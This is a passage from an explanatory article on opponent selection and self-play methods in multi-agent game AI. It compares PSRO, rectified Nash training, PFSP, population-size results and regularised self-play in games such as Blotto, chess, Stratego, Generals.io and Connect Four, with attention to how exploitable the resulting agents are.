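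PSRO's protection against exploitation comes from drawing an agent at random from the final mixture before each game, much as DeepMind did against TLO and MaNa. Any single agent may still be easy to beat. In the Street Fighter experiment, adversaries won about nine in ten games against PSRO's best agents.

PSRO can also stop too early. Suppose agents can play rock, paper or scissors with more or less skill, and the population has one player of each type, each winning only 60 per cent of its favourable match-ups. An even mixture of the three may already be unbeatable on average, so PSRO would stop training, even though a more skilful paper player would beat a rock player far more often.

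### Training on wins

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a measure that rises when the paper player improves in this way, and they called it effective diversity:

d = Σ_i Σ_j p_i p_j max(φ_ij, 0)

p_i is agent i's share of the Nash mixture, and φ_ij is its win rate against agent j minus one half. For the three clumsy players, each of the three winning match-ups contributes 1/3 × 1/3 × 0.1, so their effective diversity is 0.033. It would be 0.167 if each player always won its favourable match-up. Relative population performance (RPP) cannot distinguish these two populations, because their even mixtures tie. Effective diversity is zero if one agent beats all the others, and adding a copy of an agent does not change it.

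Their training rule, the rectified Nash response, increases this quantity. Each agent in the Nash mixture gets a successor that trains only against the members the agent beats or ties with, in proportion to their shares of the mixture. ("Rectified" refers to replacing negative values with zero.) Rock's successor therefore practises against scissors and ignores paper. This would prepare a single agent poorly for a tournament, but the population also has a scissors player that beats paper.

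The rule can fail when every agent has some small weakness that only a tailor-made opponent can exploit. The population then fills with specialists, each with tricks that work against only one opponent.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the rule in Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide 10 coins each among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. The game has many cycles. For example, a 4–3–3 split beats 6–2–2, which beats 5–4–1, which beats 4–3–3. The researchers gave four methods the same number of calls to the learning algorithm and compared the resulting populations by RPP. The rectified rule performed best across a wide range of training budgets. Ordinary PSRO and equal weighting of past agents performed about equally well, and self-play did worst.

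However, self-play was at a disadvantage because it entered only its final agent against whole populations. When it also entered all its past versions, it slightly outperformed both ordinary PSRO and equal weighting in Blotto. In the paper's other test game, a continuous game related to Blotto, it still came last, but by a smaller margin.

Blotto may also make methods that seek variety look better than they would in other games. Czarnecki and colleagues found that stronger Blotto play requires mixing more and more strategies, whereas in games people play for fun, cycles shrink among the strongest strategies. The comparison also used RPP, which gives little information about how exploitable any one agent was.

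### Outwards or inwards

Balduzzi and colleagues also considered the reverse rule, which trains agents against the ones they lose to. Their test of it is a calculation in a toy game, not a training run in Blotto. In this "disc game", each agent is a point v = (v₁, v₂) inside a disc, and its advantage over another agent w is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

"Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-Sum Games" describes a game in which each agent is a point on a disc. The agent at the centre ties with everyone. Rock, scissors and paper can sit at equal distances from the centre, 120 degrees apart, so that each beats the next one anticlockwise. Their wins are more decisive when they are farther out. The paper found that training each agent against the one it beats moves all three outwards, while training each against the one that beats it moves them inwards. It concluded that working on weak points does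 not encourage variety.

But distance from the centre also determines how exploitable an agent is. The best response to an agent sits on the edge of the disc, a quarter turn away, and its gain is the disc's radius times the agent's distance from the centre. If all three agents start at distance 1, well inside the edge, and take one learning step of size 0.1, the two rules have these effects:

| Each agent trains against | New distance from the centre | Advantage in each winning match-up | Exploitability of each agent |
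|---|---|---|---|
| The agent it beats | 1.09 | Up 18% | Up 9% |
| The agent that beats it | 0.91 | Down 16% | Down 9% |

The reverse rule makes the population less varied but makes every agent in it harder to exploit. The better rule therefore depends on whether a team wants a varied population or one robust agent.

PFSP does even better than the reverse rule here. Suppose a main agent starts at rock's position and trains against frozen snapshots of all three players. Under FSP, the three pushes on the agent cancel out, so it does not move. Under f_hard with p = 1, if win rates rise in proportion to advantage, the combined push points straight at the centre, where no opponent can exploit the agent. This result depends on the snapshots being evenly spaced. With uneven match-ups, PFSP can settle somewhere other than the equilibrium.

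The main agent's training also depends on the snapshots staying where they are. If every agent in the league moved inwards, none would play a strong version of rock, paper or scissors any more, and the main agent would have little to defend against. AlphaStar avoids this by having exploiters supply extreme strategies, snapshots preserve them, and the main agent learn to withstand them all. Czarnecki and colleagues describe the exploiters as an attempt to cover the game's cycles. AlphaStar's payoff matrix fits that description, since nearly all the strong cycles among its Protoss players included an exploiter.

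DeepMind's exploiters get their variety from resets and narrow targets rather than from the rectified rule. A newly reset exploiter loses to most of the league, so the rule would leave it few opponents.

### How large must a population be?

A population can support steady progress only if it covers enough strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a result about how many are enough in an idealised game whose strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a layer beats every strategy in the layers below it, and cycles occur only within layers. From the strongest layer to the weakest, the layers widen and then narrow, like a spinning top.

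Training keeps a population of fixed size. In each round, the learning algorithm finds a strategy that beats every current member and replaces one of them with it. If the population's strongest member is already above the widest layer, the theorem guarantees that the population reaches the top layer if it is at least as large as that member's layer. Otherwise, the population must be at least as large as the widest layer.

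For example, a game might have layers of 1, 3, 9 and 5 strategies, from top to bottom. A population of nine will reach the top from any starting point, but once one member is in the three-strategy layer, a population of three is enough.

A newcomer beats the strongest member of the population, so it cannot come from a lower layer than that member. If it comes from the same layer, it must beat every strategy from that layer already in the population. No strategy can beat itself, so once the population holds the whole layer, the next newcomer must come from a higher layer.

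The choice of which member to remove matters. Suppose the population contains rock and two weaker strategies from a lower layer. If each newcomer replaced the previous one, paper would replace rock, scissors would replace paper, rock would replace scissors, and the cycle would repeat forever. Discarding the oldest member, as Czarnecki and colleagues did in their simulations, prevents this.

The assumptions are demanding. The game must be finite and symmetric, with deterministic strategies and perfectly ordered layers, but the paper says real games are not perfectly ordered. Every new agent must also beat every existing member, whereas PFSP only gives an agent more practice against opponents it loses to.

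The theorem still offers a reason why human data helped AlphaStar so much. An agent that starts by imitating good players begins higher up, where the layers are narrower, so a smaller league may be enough. Czarnecki and colleagues make this argument for good starting points in general.

Reaching the top layer does not always make an agent robust. If the layer contains a single strategy, that strategy beats all the others. But if the layer's strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, every agent in it still loses to another one.

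### Six matchmakers in chess

If a game has few cycles among strong players, the choice of opponent should matter less. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, trained teams of chess players based on AlphaZero and compared six ways of matching them:

- Each player plays only itself.
- Each player meets all members of the team equally often.
- Each player meets itself and the players before it in a fixed order, equally often, as in fictitious play.
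- Each player meets those same opponents in the proportions of a Nash mixture, as in PSRO.
- Each player meets only the members of that mixture it beats or ties with, as in the rectified rule.
- All players but the last form a cycle in which each targets another, and the last trains against a Nash mixture of the whole team.

They ran the comparison four times, with and without a reward for playing differently from teammates, and with and without letting players use information about their opponent's identity when planning moves. No matchmaker had a significant advantage. The highest-scoring one varied between versions, and on the two largest puzzle sets, with 1,088 and 560 positions, they all scored about the same.

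Zahavy and colleagues suggest that chess is too transitive to benefit from matchmaking designed for cycles. That is plausible, but all the players also shared one network and learned at the same time, so the teams, unlike a league, had no frozen snapshots to preserve old strategies. The six rules also did not include PFSP.

Puzzle scores also don't show whether a player is exploitable. A matchmaker might remove a weakness that an opponent could steer towards in every game, even if the player solves no more puzzles as a result. Variety did help in other ways, as the team was 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero when it chose a suitable player for each opening.

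### Opponents for a language model

Opponent strength mattered more in an experiment with a language model. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on six games, including Connect Four, Nim and a simple form of poker. The model trained against a copy of itself, a player that moved at random, or a search program set to one of six strengths.

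The method scores each move by how often the model won after playing it in that position. The model first learns to imitate moves that won more than half the time, then learns to prefer those moves to the rest. The researchers tested the trained model against four fixed opponents: a random player, the strongest search program, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Self-play worked best. It produced the widest range of moves and the most even balance of good and bad ones. When one side was much stronger, it kept winning in the same few ways. The researchers also repeated examples from games against the weakest search program until the numbers of good and bad moves matched those from self-play. This lowered the trained model's win rate, so self-play's advantage did not come simply from having more data.

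This supports the idea behind f_var, the PFSP weighting that favours evenly matched opponents, but also shows a limit of choosing opponents by win rate. Before training, the model beat the random player in only 57 per cent of games. f_var would therefore give that player 98 per cent as much weight as a copy of the model, although self-play trained the model better.

After self-play training, the model won 55 per cent of its games against GPT-4, and its average win rate across the four opponents rose from 32 to 50 per cent. But it lost every test game of Connect Four and Nim to the strongest search program. These losses show that the model was as exploitable as possible in those two games, even though nobody had trained the program to exploit it.

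The researchers also briefly trained the model against older opponents, first its original version and then the version from the first round of self-play. Performance improved at first and then fell slightly, which they attribute to overfitting. They used one fixed sequence of opponents rather than a mixture of old versions, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether a league would have helped.

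### Superhuman Stratego without a league

Another approach keeps self-play but changes how the agent learns from it. Regularised self-play penalises the agent for moving too far from a reference policy, which makes the cycling shrink over time. The goal is for the newest agent, not just the average of all past versions, to settle near an equilibrium.

DeepMind used this approach in DeepNash, its agent for the board game Stratego. Each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag, and a piece's type stays hidden from the opponent until it fights. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash reached expert level using self-play and no search. Zhang and colleagues write in their survey of self-play that it ranked third among players on the online platform Gravon.

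Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) went further in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* with Ataraxos, an agent that cost a few thousand dollars to train. Early in training, they used a strong penalty and large updates so that the agent learned quickly without cycling. They then reduced both together, because a strong penalty would eventually keep the agent from playing its best.

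Ataraxos also searches before each move. One network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the agent plays out its candidate moves under many such predictions. It then makes one more learning update, for that decision only, and uses the result to choose its move.

Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and earned an extra $100 for each win. This is close to the test that DeepMind never gave AlphaStar. If, after ten games, he had found a strategy that won 60 per cent of the time, he would have had about one chance in 600 of winning at most one of the last ten.

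Sokota and colleagues also trained an agent for Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. The agent won four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players.

These series are good evidence against weaknesses that an expert can find in a few weeks, but weaker evidence about what a trained adversary could find, since KataGo's ring weakness went unnoticed through three years of public use. Stratego is also easier to train for than StarCraft in some ways. Unlike AlphaStar's developers, Sokota and colleagues had a simulator that ran millions of moves per second and a game in which players take turns, which leaves time to search.

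### Plain self-play in a real-time game

Generals.io is closer to StarCraft II. Players move armies around a grid every half second, see only the squares next to their own territory, and try to capture the opponent's general. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent entirely against its current self, without human games, past opponents, a reference policy or any reward other than the result. The only safeguard against settling on a narrow strategy was a bonus for keeping the agent's choices random.

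A new agent almost never found the enemy general by chance, so training began with the generals two to six squares apart and gradually increased the distance. After seven days on four GPUs, the agent was superhuman. It ranked first on the public ladder in all ten weeks of a two-month trial and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

This is strong evidence that training an agent for a real-time game with hidden information does not always require a league. But Generals.io has only one type of unit, so it lacks StarCraft's counters between units. An agent also has at most 4,761 options per turn, compared with about 10²⁶ for AlphaStar. A family of strategies, like invisible Banshees, is therefore less likely to go unexplored.

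The 256-game series gave one strong player plenty of practice, but that player won only 26 per cent of the games. The overall score doesn't show whether the player was improving by the end, which would matter more for exploitability.

Straka and colleagues cite direct measurements from a large study by Rudolph and colleagues of standard benchmark games with hidden information. In that study, carefully tuned self-play with a simple regulariser matched or outperformed PSRO on exploitability. This seriously challenges the idea that choosing opponents well is essential, at least in games much smaller than StarCraft II.

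### When a moving reference helps

The choice of reference policy matters too. A fixed reference keeps pulling the agent away from the equilibrium unless the trainer gradually removes the penalty. DeepNash's method instead uses a snapshot of the agent and replaces it from time to time. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) tested a running average of the agent's own past policies.

In a small game, one GARIP step works like this. The agent takes an ordinary learning step from its current policy x_t to a provisional policy x′, and then moves part of the way back towards the average of its past policies, x̄_t:

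x_{t+1} = (1 − β)x′ + βx̄_t

With the default β of 0.02, the second move pulls the provisional policy 2 per cent of the way towards the average. If the learning steps alone would keep the agent circling at a constant distance, 100 steps with this pull would shrink the circle to about 13 per cent of its size. At an equilibrium, the agent and its average are the same, so the pull disappears.

Savcı then trained agents for four board games, froze them and trained a new adversary against each. The table gives the adversary's win rate. "Average opponent" means the agent trained against an average of its past policies, which is related to FSP but differs from sampling snapshots.

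| Game | GARIP | Snapshot reference | Fixed reference | Plain self-play | Average opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 43% | 44% | 76% | 79% | 86% |
| Othello | 55% | 67% | 92% | 94% | 86% |
| Animal Shogi | 43% | 52% | 87% | 25% | 58% |
| Hex | 92% | 89% | 96% | 93% | 96% |

In Connect Four and Othello, a moving reference made the agents much harder to beat. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, plain self-play did best. Savcı attributes this to self-play cycling in the first two games but converging in Animal Shogi, where the penalty only holds the agent back. The training curves support this explanation. The adversary's win rate against plain self-play fell from 52 to 28 per cent during training in Animal Shogi but stayed around 80 or 90 per cent in Connect Four. In Hex, no method learned to play well enough for a meaningful comparison.

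However, the adversaries had less training than the agents. An exact copy of a frozen agent would win about half its games, ignoring draws, so an adversary that wins only 25 per cent is far from a best response. Plain self-play also produced the strongest Animal Shogi player in direct matches, which may have made it hard for a new adversary to catch up. The result in Connect Four and Othello is more convincing, because adversaries with the same budget learned to beat the other agents.

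The benefit may not carry over to every game with cycles. EMAgnet also used a running average, but its agents in Footsies were no harder to exploit than those trained by plain self-play. A slow average can also do harm by pulling the agent back towards an older policy that it has already improved on. In a simple coin-collecting game, GARIP's default setting avoided this problem in all 40 runs, while a comparable snapshot setting failed in 10 of 40. Over the full range of settings tested, the two methods failed about equally often.

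A reference policy can be used alongside a league. AlphaStar already penalized agents for departing from human play, which served as a fixed reference, and TStarBot-X penalized them for differing from a recent snapshot, which is close to DeepNash's method. Neither project measured how much its penalty reduced exploitability.

Separating the effect of a league from the effect of regularising towards a moving reference would take four training runs on a StarCraft-like game, all with equal computing power. The runs would use plain self-play, self-play with a moving reference, a league, and a league with a moving reference. Training adversaries from several starting points against a frozen copy of each agent would then show whether exploiters still find weaknesses that regularised self-play leaves behind.
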